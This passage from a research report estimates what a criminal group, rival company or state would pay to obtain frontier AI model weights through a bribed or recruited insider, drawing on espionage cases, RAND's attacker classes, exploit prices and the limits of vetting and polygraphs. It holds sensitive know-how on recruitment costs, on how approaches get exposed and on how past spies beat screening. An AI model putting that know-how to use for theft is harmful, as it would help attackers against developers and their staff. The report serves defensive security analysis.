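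On November 24 a judge granted Alfozan bail, citing insufficient evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that bond was set at $1 million, with Alfozan to provide $500,000 and three longtime friends to guarantee the rest. Prosecutors asked the next day that he be returned to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a hearing on their request was scheduled for December 3.

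KQED also reports that a magistrate judge cited a Saudi government offer to pay a "possibly limitless" amount. Governments sometimes help their citizens in foreign courts, so such an offer is not evidence that the government bought anything. But for someone who was working for a state, a promise of support after an arrest would reduce the expected loss. The state could then offer less money up front and pay for the support only if the person was arrested.

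### What these cases can say about the price

Nobody in these six cases is known to have received money for weights, so the cases don't establish a market price. Ding's is the only offer with a figure, and like Sinovel's, it was for a salaried job. One offer from a start-up can't show what a government would pay, especially for a different kind of secret.

The cases of Ding, Li and Alfozan all involve jobs elsewhere, but the jobs may have played different roles. A new job can be the reward for a theft. Employees can also copy files when they change jobs because they think the files will be useful, without the new employer asking for anything. If this is common, companies can lose know-how to people whom no attacker has paid or even contacted.

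These cases give better evidence of how much money some AI employees already have. The $7 million in stock that Li allegedly sold equals, before adjusting for inflation, what the FBI reportedly paid for the file on Hanssen. Alfozan's bail terms imply that he can raise half a million dollars. The formula treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, but someone with several million dollars is unlikely to risk prison for the $10,000 to $99,999 that a typical paid spy in Herbig's data received. A wealthy employee with a grievance or a cause might still steal weights without being paid.

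The cases provide the least information about theft by states. No court has found that a foreign government directed or paid any of the defendants, and judges have twice considered the evidence of a government connection too weak. The cases came to light because someone noticed the copying, a leaked file or a recorder behind a television. A well-funded intelligence service that bought weights from a careful employee would try to leave none of those traces, and it could pay far more than any sum in these cases.

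## What would it cost to get frontier weights through an insider?

There seems to be no published estimate of what an attacker would spend to get a frontier model's weights through an insider. The estimate below is original, and most of its inputs are assumptions, so it can show only the order of magnitude and which inputs matter most. In symbols:

attacker's cost = F + n × a + P + H

*F* is the cost of preparation, including working out who has access to the weights. The attacker approaches *n* people, and each approach costs *a*, which includes the risk that the person reports it. *P* is the payment to the insider. *H* is the cost of handling the insider and of any technical support. The total leaves out the computing power needed to run the stolen model.

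### What the cases say about each term

The cases are most informative about the insider's payment. By the earlier formula, an engineer who would lose $20 million if caught and sees a 10 percent chance of that needs $2 million to cover the risk. If the betrayal itself feels as bad as losing another $1 million, the minimum is $3 million. That is a little less than the roughly $4 million the Russian broker promised Peter Williams for his employer's hacking tools, and well below the $7 million the FBI reportedly paid for the file on Hanssen.

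One of Williams's contracts offered $10,000 a month for support. At that rate, three years of support would cost $360,000. The buyer also needs its own staff. The CIA estimated that Tolkachev's backlog would take 11 people seven or eight weeks, or about 1.6 years of one person's time. At an assumed $250,000 per person per year, that is about $400,000. The total is about $760,000, so $1 million is a reasonable round figure.

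No case puts a figure on preparation. Half a million dollars would pay two people for a year at the same assumed rate.

The number of approaches is also a guess, because people who refuse seldom appear in the record. If one employee in 20 agreed, it would take an average of 20 approaches to recruit one. The cost of each approach is just as uncertain. It could be $100,000, with $50,000 for staff time and travel and another $50,000 for a 1 percent chance of losing $5 million through exposure. In the attempt on Tesla, a single refusal ended the operation, but one case isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

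### A worked example

With these figures, in millions of dollars, the total is:

0.5 + 20 × 0.1 + 3 + 1 = 6.5

The payment makes up slightly less than half of the $6.5 million. The total would fall to $4.6 million if the first person approached agreed, and rise to $14.5 million if only one employee in 100 agreed.

The example also assumes that the insider can deliver the weights. Some willing employees would be unable to copy the file or would get caught trying. If half of these operations failed after the attacker had spent the full amount, each successful theft would cost an average of $13 million.

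### Criminals, rivals and states

The next table shows low, central and high versions of the example for three kinds of attacker, in millions of dollars. In the low versions, the first person approached agrees and wants little money. In the high versions, many people refuse and the insider has a lot to lose. The central version for a state is the worked example.

| Attacker | Version | Preparation | Approaches | Payment | Support | Total |
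|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Low | 0.05 | 1 × 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Criminal group | Central | 0.1 | 5 × 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Criminal group | High | 0.3 | 10 × 0.2 | 4 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Rival company | Low | 0.05 | 1 × 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Rival company | Central | 0.2 | 5 × 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Rival company | High | 1 | 10 × 1 | 20 | 4 | 35 |
| State | Low | 0.1 | 1 × 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
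| State | Central | 0.5 | 20 × 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 6.5 |
| State | High | 5 | 50 × 0.5 | 60 | 10 | 100 |

The low figure for a criminal group's payment is $100,000, the top of the range that contains the median paid spy in Herbig's data. The central figure is the amount Kriuchkov offered the Tesla employee, and the high figure is roughly the amount promised in Williams's contracts.

A rival company would probably pay the insider by hiring them. The low estimate of the payment is about two years of the salary that the start-up Rongshu offered Linwei Ding. The middle and high estimates use Sinovel's terms, six years at double pay. On those terms, someone earning a little over $800,000 a year would gain about $5 million beyond their current pay, and someone earning $3.3 million would gain about $20 million. These payments would also buy the engineer's work, so they overstate what the rival would pay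 for the weights. Each approach costs a company more than it costs criminals because a company has assets that a court can seize.

The low estimate of what a state would have to pay is zero, because Ana Montes spied for Cuba for almost nothing. The high estimate is for an engineer who would lose $50 million if caught and sees a 50 percent chance of that happening, perhaps because few others can copy the file. That engineer would want $25 million to offset the risk and $5 million for the personal burden of the betrayal, or $30 million in total. If the engineer also expects to lose the payment after an arrest, it has to double to $60 million.

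In the table, criminals and companies make fewer approaches because they would probably give up sooner. A criminal group can look for an easier victim, and a company can wait for its rival's employees to apply for jobs. Their totals therefore cover only operations that succeed fairly early.

The totals range from $250,000 to $100 million, though all three central figures are between $1.8 million and $7 million. The payment affects the total most. In the state's central version, changing only the payment from its low to its high figure raises the total from $3.5 million to $63.5 million. Doing the same for the approaches raises it from $4.6 million to $29.5 million. Support and preparation matter less, and their high figures give totals of $15.5 million and $11 million, respectively.

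Approaching insiders could cost more than the payment itself if the attacker expects exposure to be very expensive. If a government thinks each approach carries a 1 percent chance of retaliation that would cost it $1 billion, each approach adds $10 million in expected cost, and 20 approaches add $200 million.

### Comparison with budgets, training costs and exploits

A criminal group on RAND's OC3 budget of $1 million could afford only the low version in the table. A state could pay for the central version within the $10 million budget of an ordinary OC4 operation, but the high version would need an OC5 budget. If the state already employed the staff for the preparation and the approaches, it would spend only about $4 million more on the central version, for the payment and support. RAND's budgets define its classes of attacker, so this comparison shows who could afford a theft but does not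 confirm the estimate.

The central estimate for a state is 1.3 percent of a $500 million training run and about 0.2 percent of a $3 billion development program. Even the high estimate is only a fifth of the cost of the training run. Paying an insider would therefore be far cheaper than training a similar model, unless the central estimate is too low by a factor of about 100.

The closest match is the price of the best software exploits. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers $5 million to $7 million for a set of exploits that can take over an iPhone without any action by its owner, according to *Edge Under Siege*, the security company TrendAI's survey of public price lists in early 2026. It offers $5 million for the Android equivalent and $2 million to $3 million for one that needs a single click in the Chrome browser. More recently, Vlcek's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*,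 a post on a security vendor's blog, put the top price for a phone exploit at $9 million.

Advertised maximums can be much higher than what sellers get. SecurityWeek reports that Operation Zero, the broker that bought from Williams, offered up to $20 million for phone exploits. Its contracts with Williams came to about $4 million for eight tools, but those were components, while the $20 million was for complete attacks on phones.

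Buyers of exploits pay largely for secrecy. TrendAI, which buys flaws and reports them to the manufacturer, estimates that brokers who keep a phone exploit secret pay about 20 to 40 times the cash prizes at its contests. A buyer of stolen weights wouldn't get the same exclusivity, because the developer still has the model and may be selling access to it.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), a paper on the economics of software flaws, gives general reasons for such differences. In its model, price depends on usefulness to the buyer, scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk and available substitutes. Production cost limits supply but does not set the price. Weights are very useful and legally risky, but several employees may be able to supply them, and partial substitutes exist. Exploit prices therefore make the central estimate look plausible,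 but they do not show what an employee would accept.

### What RAND's experts thought

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that introduced the OC classes, uses expert estimates to score how likely different attackers are to succeed with each of 38 methods of attack. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so the top score of 5 means more than 80 percent. The table gives the scores for methods that use people, followed by two alternatives.

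| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Financial or legal leverage over the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access approved by the company's leaders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
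| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The "bribes and cooperation" score also covers people who cooperate for a cause or out of a grudge, so it does not measure the effect of money alone. The experts gave criminal groups and ordinary state operations the same score, a 60 to 80 percent chance of success. The score rises only to 5 for OC5, which has a hundred times the budget of OC4. Placing a candidate depends much more on resources. Nevo and colleagues call it far more costly than approaching existing staff and expect it to be feasible mainly for states.

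The scores assume an average technology company at SL1, the lowest of RAND's security levels, so they do not apply directly to a well-defended AI developer. A company at SL1 logs access to the weights and gives new staff basic security training, but it has no insider-threat program. An attack also counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps are needed to get them. The chance of obtaining the complete file from a better-protected company would be lower, perhaps much lower.

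The score rises from 1 to 4 between OC2 and OC3 partly because OC3 includes insiders and each score represents the most capable attacker in its class. The scores are also rough averages of expert opinion. The experts broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but they disagreed widely about methods that use people. Only two of the 32 people interviewed specialized in insider threats.

Know-how looked easier to steal than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts in the companion study of algorithmic insights rated threats from people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. A rival that wants techniques for its own next model may therefore pay for those instead of the weights.

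### Do old payments apply to AI engineers?

One objection to the estimate is that no earlier insider earned as much as some AI engineers do, or held a single file worth as much as frontier weights. Williams made about $775,000 in his best full year, while the xAI engineer Xuechen Li allegedly sold $7 million of stock. Someone with $100 million at stake who sees the same 10 percent risk as the engineer in the worked example would want $10 million to cover the risk alone.

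An employee who knows what the weights are worth could also raise the price by asking for a share of that value. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's report, said the weights were worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Past sellers of bank data got less than 1 percent of the recovered taxes in Kieber's case and up to about 7 percent in North Rhine-Westphalia. If weights were worth $1 billion to a government, 1 percent would be $10 million and 7 percent would be $70 million.

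This objection seriously weakens the case for the $3 million payment in the worked example. A money-motivated employee with a fortune at stake could easily want ten times as much, and no past case contradicts that. Still, the past cases show that buyers can keep most of the value, and that an insider at an AI company might also act for almost nothing.

High pay also gives less protection against deception than against a bribe. In one of the examples Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris, an employee thinks they are helping a journalist. Such a person may not see the risk of prison or feel disloyal, however high their salary. The objection therefore makes the high versions in the table more likely but does not rule out the low ones.

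### Does money hold a state back?

A second objection is that a state with $1 billion for its highest priorities would not care whether an insider cost $3 million or $30 million. On this view, it lacks access to the right person and fears exposure and retaliation. RAND's scores fit this view, because a much larger budget hardly improves the chance of success through bribes and cooperation.

Exposure could stop an operation long before the money runs out. Suppose 5 percent of the employees approached agree and a tenth of those who refuse report it, so each approach has a 9.5 percent chance of being reported. The chance that someone agrees before anyone reports the attacker is then 5 ÷ (5 + 9.5), or about 34 percent. More money for further approaches wouldn't help if the first report put the whole company on guard.

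Banerjee suggests that a thief might have only one chance, because AI companies would tighten security after a theft, though he also thinks there could be many chances. He adds that a state would suffer diplomatically if the world learned it had stolen a frontier model from the United States.

Exposure deters an attacker less if the victim can't tell who is behind the approach. Nevo and colleagues point out that an attacker can hide both its identity and its purpose. An employee who reports the contact may lead investigators to a false name. That lowers the risk of retaliation, but the company would still know that someone was after its weights.

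The objection is strongest for OC5 operations. If the payment in the worked example rose from $3 million to $30 million, the total would be $33.5 million, which is about 3 percent of the OC5 budget but more than three times the OC4 budget. A government would have to make the operation a much higher priority, so a higher price could rule out routine attempts even if it did not stop the most determined ones.

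*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of efforts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, reaches a similar conclusion about barriers such as export controls. Raising the cost deters actors who were close to undecided, but makes little difference to a government that values the capability far above its cost. For such a government, the estimate shows only that paying an insider is affordable, so a developer should not rely on the price to keep its weights safe.

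### How other routes limit the price

A buyer who can get a similar model another way has less reason to pay an insider. The most it makes sense to spend is:

limit = cost of the alternative + (value of the weights − value of what the alternative provides)

If there are several alternatives, the lowest limit applies. The following examples again assume that the weights are worth $1 billion to a government.

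A buyer should pay an insider no more than hacking would cost, including the risk, because hacking gives the buyer the same file. For example, if a government could break in for $10 million, that is the most it should spend on an insider. Hacking is a realistic alternative, at least for leading states. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues concluded that no developer could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. Pesoli and colleagues note that attackers switch between software flaws, stolen credentials and insiders, and that using stolen credentials or insiders can cost less than developing a new exploit.

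AI has made finding software flaws much cheaper. *The falling cost of a hack*, by Xint, a company that sells AI security tools, describes a test on a critical flaw in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. An AI model had earlier spent 25 hours and $350 without finding the flaw. By September 2026, a newer model had found it in 13 minutes for about $4. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists a run of breaches in November 2026, including one at the AI company Lightning AI.

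Hacking can remain expensive even when flaws are cheap to find. The attacker needs a reliable exploit, often has to combine several, and must avoid detection, so Pesoli and colleagues do not expect the price of a working attack to fall to the cost of running an AI model. Exploits may also stop working sooner. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026), who heads a company that researches ways to attack software, argues that when AI models are searching the same programs, a buyer must assume that someone else will soon find the flaw and get it fixed. Hacking could therefore become cheaper to attempt but require a steady supply of new exploits. If AI also helps developers secure their computers faster than attackers can break in, hacking will cost more and insiders will become more attractive.

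*Distillation* means training a copy on another model's answers. It requires many questions and a lot of computing power, but no access to the weights. In April 2026 the White House accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", as quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. By 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service.

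A distilled copy is only a partial substitute. The same White House memorandum says that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). If a copy cost $20 million and provided 80 percent of the original's value, the government's limit for an insider would be $220 million. If it provided 98 percent, the limit would be $40 million. In testimony to the US Senate, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) warned against giving distillation too much credit for China's progress and counted genuine innovation by Chinese engineers among several factors that matter at least as much. Such innovation also limits what stolen weights are worth, because a country that can build a good model itself gains less from someone else's.

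*Waiting* costs no money but delays access to the model. Sytsma observes that once a developer has shown something is possible, others can usually reproduce it at a falling cost as chips and methods improve and knowledge spreads. Suppose the weights would provide their $1 billion of value evenly over two years, and an equally good open model will appear in three months. A government that waits loses an eighth of the value, so it should spend no more than $125 million to avoid the delay. If it needs the model for a war or crisis during those months, most of the value could fall within them, and the limit would be much higher.

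With these figures, distillation and waiting would not rule out any version in the table, though a 98 percent copy would make the state's high version a bad deal. If a rival or a state could hack instead, the $10 million limit from hacking would rule out its high version.

The limits are weakest for a model the developer has not released. Nobody outside the company can distill a model they cannot query, and an open equivalent may take longer to appear. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, which would make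 the unreleased ones more attractive to thieves. A state that wanted such a model could still try to hack the developer, but if that looked too difficult, it might pay an insider far more than any payment in the table.

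## Does vetting employees raise that cost?

Vetting covers a person's background, finances, ties and conduct. Before hiring, it can screen out applicants sent by an attacker and those who look easy to bribe or blackmail. During employment, it can detect new debts, secret contacts or unexplained money. It may also deter people who expect to fail from applying or from working with an attacker.

### Checks before hiring

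Chinese intelligence officers tried to plant Glenn Shriver, an American, in the US government, paying him $70,000 to seek jobs at the State Department and the CIA. He failed the entrance exam for diplomats twice and lied about his Chinese contacts during the CIA's screening. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2010, having never gained access to government secrets.

Cuba had more success with Ana Montes. According to *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019), Cuban intelligence recruited her before she had any useful access, told her to apply to the Defense Intelligence Agency, and coached her to pass a polygraph. Herbig adds that she practiced on a polygraph during a secret training trip to Cuba in March 1985. In her background investigation, Montes lied about her drug use and about when she had received her master's degree. One phone call to the university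 would have exposed the lie about the degree. She admitted both lies in 1991 but kept her security clearance until her arrest ten years later.

In Herbig's data, 138 of the 209 offenders held a clearance when they began spying, so they had already passed the government's checks. These failures don't show that vetting before hiring is useless. The data leave out applicants whom the checks turned away, some of whom might have become spies, and millions of other people with clearances never spied.

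Screening out planted candidates protects an AI company from a method that RAND already expected to be feasible mainly for states. An attacker who cannot get a candidate hired can still approach existing employees, most of whom passed their checks years before anyone tried to recruit them.

### Trouble that starts after hiring

No reliable average exists for the time between hiring and the first act of espionage, but the offenders' ages give some idea. Of the 67 people in Herbig's data who began in 1990 or later, 34 were at least 40 years old. Montes was a spy from her first day, Hanssen began about three years after joining the FBI, and Ames began after about 23 years at the CIA. Linwei Ding started copying files about three years after Google hired him.

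Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was working for Moscow. He also paid $540,000 in cash for a house, which a routine look at his finances should have flagged. Hanssen never took a polygraph test in his 25 years at the FBI. Testing might have caught him, but Ames's results give reason to doubt it.

The CIA tightened its checks after Ames's arrest. Camp reports that all its officers had to submit travel and financial reports for review. One of them, Harold Nicholson, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and failed a routine polygraph in October 1995. Investigators then examined his travel and his unexplained bank deposits, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996. He had spied for 29 months, compared with nearly nine years for Ames. The polygraph was only part of the reason he was caught sooner, since the CIA and FBI had also begun to share far more information.

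Long gaps between checks let a spy work longer before being caught. In 1985 a routine polygraph test revealed that Sharon Scranage, a CIA employee in Ghana, had been passing secrets to the Ghanaian government for two years. A security officer had earlier noticed a photograph of a man in her bed and warned her about relationships with foreigners. The CIA decided that the photograph wasn't enough to justify a polygraph, and according to Camp, she kept passing secrets for another year.

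The US government has tried to close such gaps. It used to repeat background investigations every five years for people with Top Secret clearances and every ten years for those with Secret clearances. Under *continuous vetting*, computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert an investigator to anything worrying. By late 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled its whole cleared workforce.

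There seems to be no published count of spies caught this way. Korbein Schultz, the Army analyst, and Jinchao Wei, the Navy sailor, both began selling information in 2022, when the system already covered them. Investigators caught each within about two years, but the public record does not show whether an automated alert helped. A computer can find records of arrests and unpaid debts, but a secret meeting usually leaves no record for it to find.

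Financial checks may also work less well on AI engineers than on civil servants. Ames's house stood out because his salary could not have paid for it. An engineer who has just sold $7 million of company stock could buy the same house without arousing suspicion, and a $3 million bribe might be hard to notice among legitimate investments.

Vetting that relies on employees to report their own contacts can miss the ones they hide. Benjamin Bishop, a defense contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance, had to disclose his relationships with foreigners. According to Herbig, Bishop hid his affair with a Chinese graduate student, to whom he was giving classified information, by writing a masculine version of her name on the disclosure form.

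### Offenders without a clearance

Some offenders had never gone through the strictest checks or had left the jobs that required them. Herbig counts 62 people, 30 percent of the total, who had no clearance when they began. Their share rose from 18 percent of those who started before 1980 to 43 percent of those who started in 1990 or later, partly because prosecutors now treat more kinds of offense as espionage.

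Of these 62 people, 22 relied on an accomplice who had access to secrets or remembered them. Ten remembered secrets they had once been allowed to see, and two had kept documents to sell after losing their access. Five stole classified material, and two falsely claimed to have some. The remaining 21 passed unclassified information, though export laws restricted some of it.

Randy Jeffries, one of the five who stole classified material, was a messenger for a company that transcribed testimony for government agencies and congressional committees. He had no clearance because he was returning to work after treatment for drug addiction. In 1985 he took home classified pages he was supposed to destroy and offered them to the Soviet Union. His employer had been lying to government inspectors about its security.

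An AI company has people in similar positions, including suppliers' workers, customers' employees and the families of its own staff. The leak of Mistral's model came from a customer, and Samaneh Ghandali allegedly obtained another company's secrets through her husband. Former employees are less of a worry, since nobody can memorize the weights. But vetting the engineers does little good if an unvetted contractor can copy the file.

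### Why a fairly accurate test still fails

Spies are so rare that most of the people flagged by even a good test will be loyal. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee review, gives an example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes the test has an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The committee expected polygraph screening to be less accurate than that.

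The examiner has to choose between a sensitive setting, which catches most of the spies but also flags many loyal employees, and a strict one, which spares the loyal employees but misses most of the spies. The table shows the committee's results for 10,000 people and what the same error rates would produce in smaller groups.

| People tested | Spies among them | Setting | Spies flagged | Loyal people flagged |
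|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 |
| 10,000 | 10 | Strict | 2 | 39 |
| 2,000 | 2 | Sensitive | 1.6 | 320 |
| 2,000 | 2 | Strict | 0.4 | 8 |
| 200 | 1 | Sensitive | 0.8 | 32 |
| 200 | 1 | Strict | 0.2 | 0.8 |

At a company of 2,000 people with two spies, only about one in 200 of those who failed the sensitive test would be a spy. Even two spies is a pessimistic assumption, because at Taylor and Snow's maximum rate of 1 in 100,000, a company of that size would average 0.02 spies. At that rate, only one in 20,000 of those who failed would be a spy.

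Checks on debt, travel and foreign relatives have the same problem. A company can reduce it by testing fewer people. If it tested only the 200 employees who could reach the weights, the sensitive setting would flag about 32 loyal people, few enough to investigate individually. If the test were as accurate as the example assumes, it would have an 80 percent chance of flagging a spy among the 200.

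The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for government agencies to rely on in screening employees. It warned that trained people might beat the test, and that too much faith in the results could lead agencies to relax other precautions. It also thought testing probably deterred some offenders and led others to confess. Those benefits depend on people believing that the test works, so a spy coached by a foreign service may not be deterred.

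Most AI companies could not use the polygraph this way. IT World Canada reports that private companies may not use it, although the government can. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which sets this restriction, has some exceptions, such as for investigating a specific theft.

### Nationality

Some American politicians have proposed keeping foreigners, especially Chinese citizens, out of sensitive research. The most extensive data on the subject are in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh 2021), an analysis for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favors immigration. The analysis identifies 1,485 people who spied in the United States between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 (60 percent) were born abroad, 583 (39 percent) were born in the United States, and 12 were of unknown origin. China was the most common foreign birthplace, with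 184 people, or about six a year.

According to Nowrasteh, the chance that a foreign-born person in the United States would spy and be identified was about 1 in 2.2 million per year, compared with 1 in 13.1 million for someone born there. Although the first rate is about six times the second, a company with 1,000 foreign-born employees would still expect only one identified spy every 2,200 years. The true risk at a frontier AI company must be far higher, because foreign governments have a reason to approach its staff, but these figures don't show how much higher.

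The sixfold difference may not apply to AI companies either. More than half of the cases involve violations of arms export law. Mexico is the second most common foreign birthplace, with 172 people, many of whom supplied weapons to drug cartels. Companies were the victims in only 16 percent of cases.

The figures also depend on whom the authorities investigate and charge. The legal scholar Andrew Chongseh Kim studied prosecutions from 1997 to 2015 under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. About one in five defendants of Asian descent was never found guilty of spying or any other serious crime, roughly twice the rate for other defendants. That suggests prosecutors brought weaker cases against people of Asian descent. The study doesn't show how many people in the Cato data were innocent, because those data also cover other crimes.

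Even if the sixfold difference held at AI companies, excluding foreign-born staff would be a crude defense. At a company where half of 2,000 employees were born abroad, it would remove 1,000 people, nearly all of them loyal. An attacker would still need only one of the other 1,000 to agree, and Ames, Hanssen and Walker were all born in the United States.

The company would also lose many of its best researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the share who had earned it in the United States. Some of those turned away would presumably work for foreign rivals, which could then legally gain the same algorithmic insights that the ban was meant to protect from theft.

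Foreign governments do exploit personal ties. According to Camp, Hungarian intelligence recruited Zoltan Szabo, a Hungarian-born American sergeant, partly by promising better treatment for his parents in Hungary. Szabo later brought Clyde Conrad into espionage. An employer can check for that kind of pressure by looking at a person's circumstances, which reveal much more than a passport does, and can then offer help. Nowrasteh likewise supports excluding individuals who pose a threat but finds that the danger does not justify a general ban on immigration from China.

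### Vetting at AI companies

AI companies disclose little about how they vet their staff. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI were among the technology companies that had stepped up screening because of concerns about Chinese espionage. In a February 2026 report quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged that its security standard at the time was not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders". OpenAI had employed Abdulrahman Alfozan for over a year when its staff found the recorder he is accused of planting, though there is no public evidence that better vetting would have flagged him.

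Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators how they check candidates for high-risk jobs, how many employees they have flagged, and what action they took. They recommend keeping most of this confidential, since the details could help a thief. That would still leave outsiders unable to compare companies. Delaney and colleagues also warn that even the best personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from foreign agents.

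*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal, drawing on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders in industry and government. According to the paper, company checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. Government investigators also look at finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use and social media, and giving them a false answer can be a crime.

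Gekker and colleagues describe two ways to bring such checks to AI companies. The government could extend its security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, or it could run narrower checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance. Either way, they want companies to repeat the checks periodically and whenever someone gains more sensitive access.

The US government normally grants security clearances only to citizens, so if access to the weights required one, most noncitizens would lose access regardless of their conduct. Narrower checks could cover noncitizens too, though investigators may struggle to verify records in a country whose government will not cooperate. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that overly strict rules could slow research and put off talented people.

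The experts ranked the adapted government checks tenth for cost-effectiveness among possible AI security priorities, but not in the top ten for importance. Those rankings seem about right for a measure that is fairly cheap but limited in what it can catch.

Companies cannot simply copy the government's methods. They generally need an applicant's written permission to buy a background report, and federal law restricts hiring decisions based on national origin or citizenship. Gekker and colleagues say that new legislation would have to specify which companies must comply, who enforces the rules, and how to protect trade secrets that companies share with the government.

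It is unclear whether the White House's agreement with six leading AI companies will change this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The control standards could include staff vetting, but nothing announced so far commits the companies to it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding.

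### What vetting adds to the attacker's cost

Vetting mainly affects how many people an attacker has to approach and how much an insider wants in return. In the earlier example of a state recruiting an engineer, the total cost was $6.5 million, with 20 approaches and a $3 million payment.

Suppose that vetting removes half of the employees who would say yes, so the attacker needs an average of 40 approaches. Suppose also that continuous checks raise the engineer's estimate of the chance of getting caught from 10 to 15 percent. With $20 million to lose, the engineer would then want another $1 million. If preparation and support cost the same as before, the new total in millions of dollars is:

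0.5 + 40 × 0.1 + 4 + 1 = 9.5

The cost rises by almost half but stays just within the $10 million budget of an ordinary state operation. Both assumptions probably overstate how well vetting works, given how often spies have passed the government's much stricter checks.

Vetting could have a larger effect on the attacker's chance of success. If 5 percent of employees would agree and a tenth of the others would report the approach, the attacker has a 34 percent chance of recruiting someone before being reported. If vetting halved the share who would agree, that chance would fall to about 20 percent. If, in addition, a fifth of those who refused reported the approach, it would fall to about 11 percent.

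Whether people report a colleague depends more on training and trust than on background checks. Conrad approached at least four fellow soldiers about an illegal moneymaking scheme, and Camp found that none of them reported it. One assumed that Conrad "had something going, like almost everyone else" in the Army then. By contrast, a colleague who had just attended a compulsory briefing on espionage was the first to suspect Montes. Gathering enough evidence to arrest her still took five more years.

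Heavy-handed vetting could even make an insider cheaper to recruit, because some loyal employees may come to resent a company that treats hundreds of them as suspects. The engineer's reluctance to betray the company added $1 million to the minimum payment. If a false accusation replaced that reluctance with a grievance that lowered the payment by $1 million, the minimum would fall by $2 million in total, twice what the continuous checks had added.

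## Does paying employees more raise that cost?

An employee with a better job has more to lose, so higher pay should make an insider more expensive. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) applies this reasoning to law enforcers who might take bribes. Enforcers who earn more than they could elsewhere risk losing the difference if their employer catches them taking bribes and fires them. How much this deters them depends on how likely the employer is to catch them.

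### What the threat of losing pay is worth

Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis (2025), in *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?*, set out a one-year version of the model. An official earns *w* and could earn *v* in another job. With probability *p* the official gets caught, loses both the job and the bribe, and has to live on *v*. Otherwise the official keeps the salary and the bribe. The smallest bribe worth taking is:

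b = (w − v) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Someone who earns $100,000 more than they could elsewhere would want a bribe of at least $100,000 if the chance of getting caught is 50 percent. At 10 percent they would want about $11,000, and at 1 percent about $1,000. If offenders go to prison instead of only losing their jobs, *v*, the amount they could earn elsewhere, falls to zero and their whole salary is at stake.

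The same logic applies to the *c* × *L* part of the earlier condition for accepting a payment. Suppose an engineer would lose $5 million in unvested shares if caught. At a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the shares add $2.5 million to the smallest payment the engineer would accept. At a 5 percent chance, they add only $250,000. If the engineer also expects to lose the payment after an arrest, the shares add $5 million at 50 percent and about $263,000 at 5 percent.

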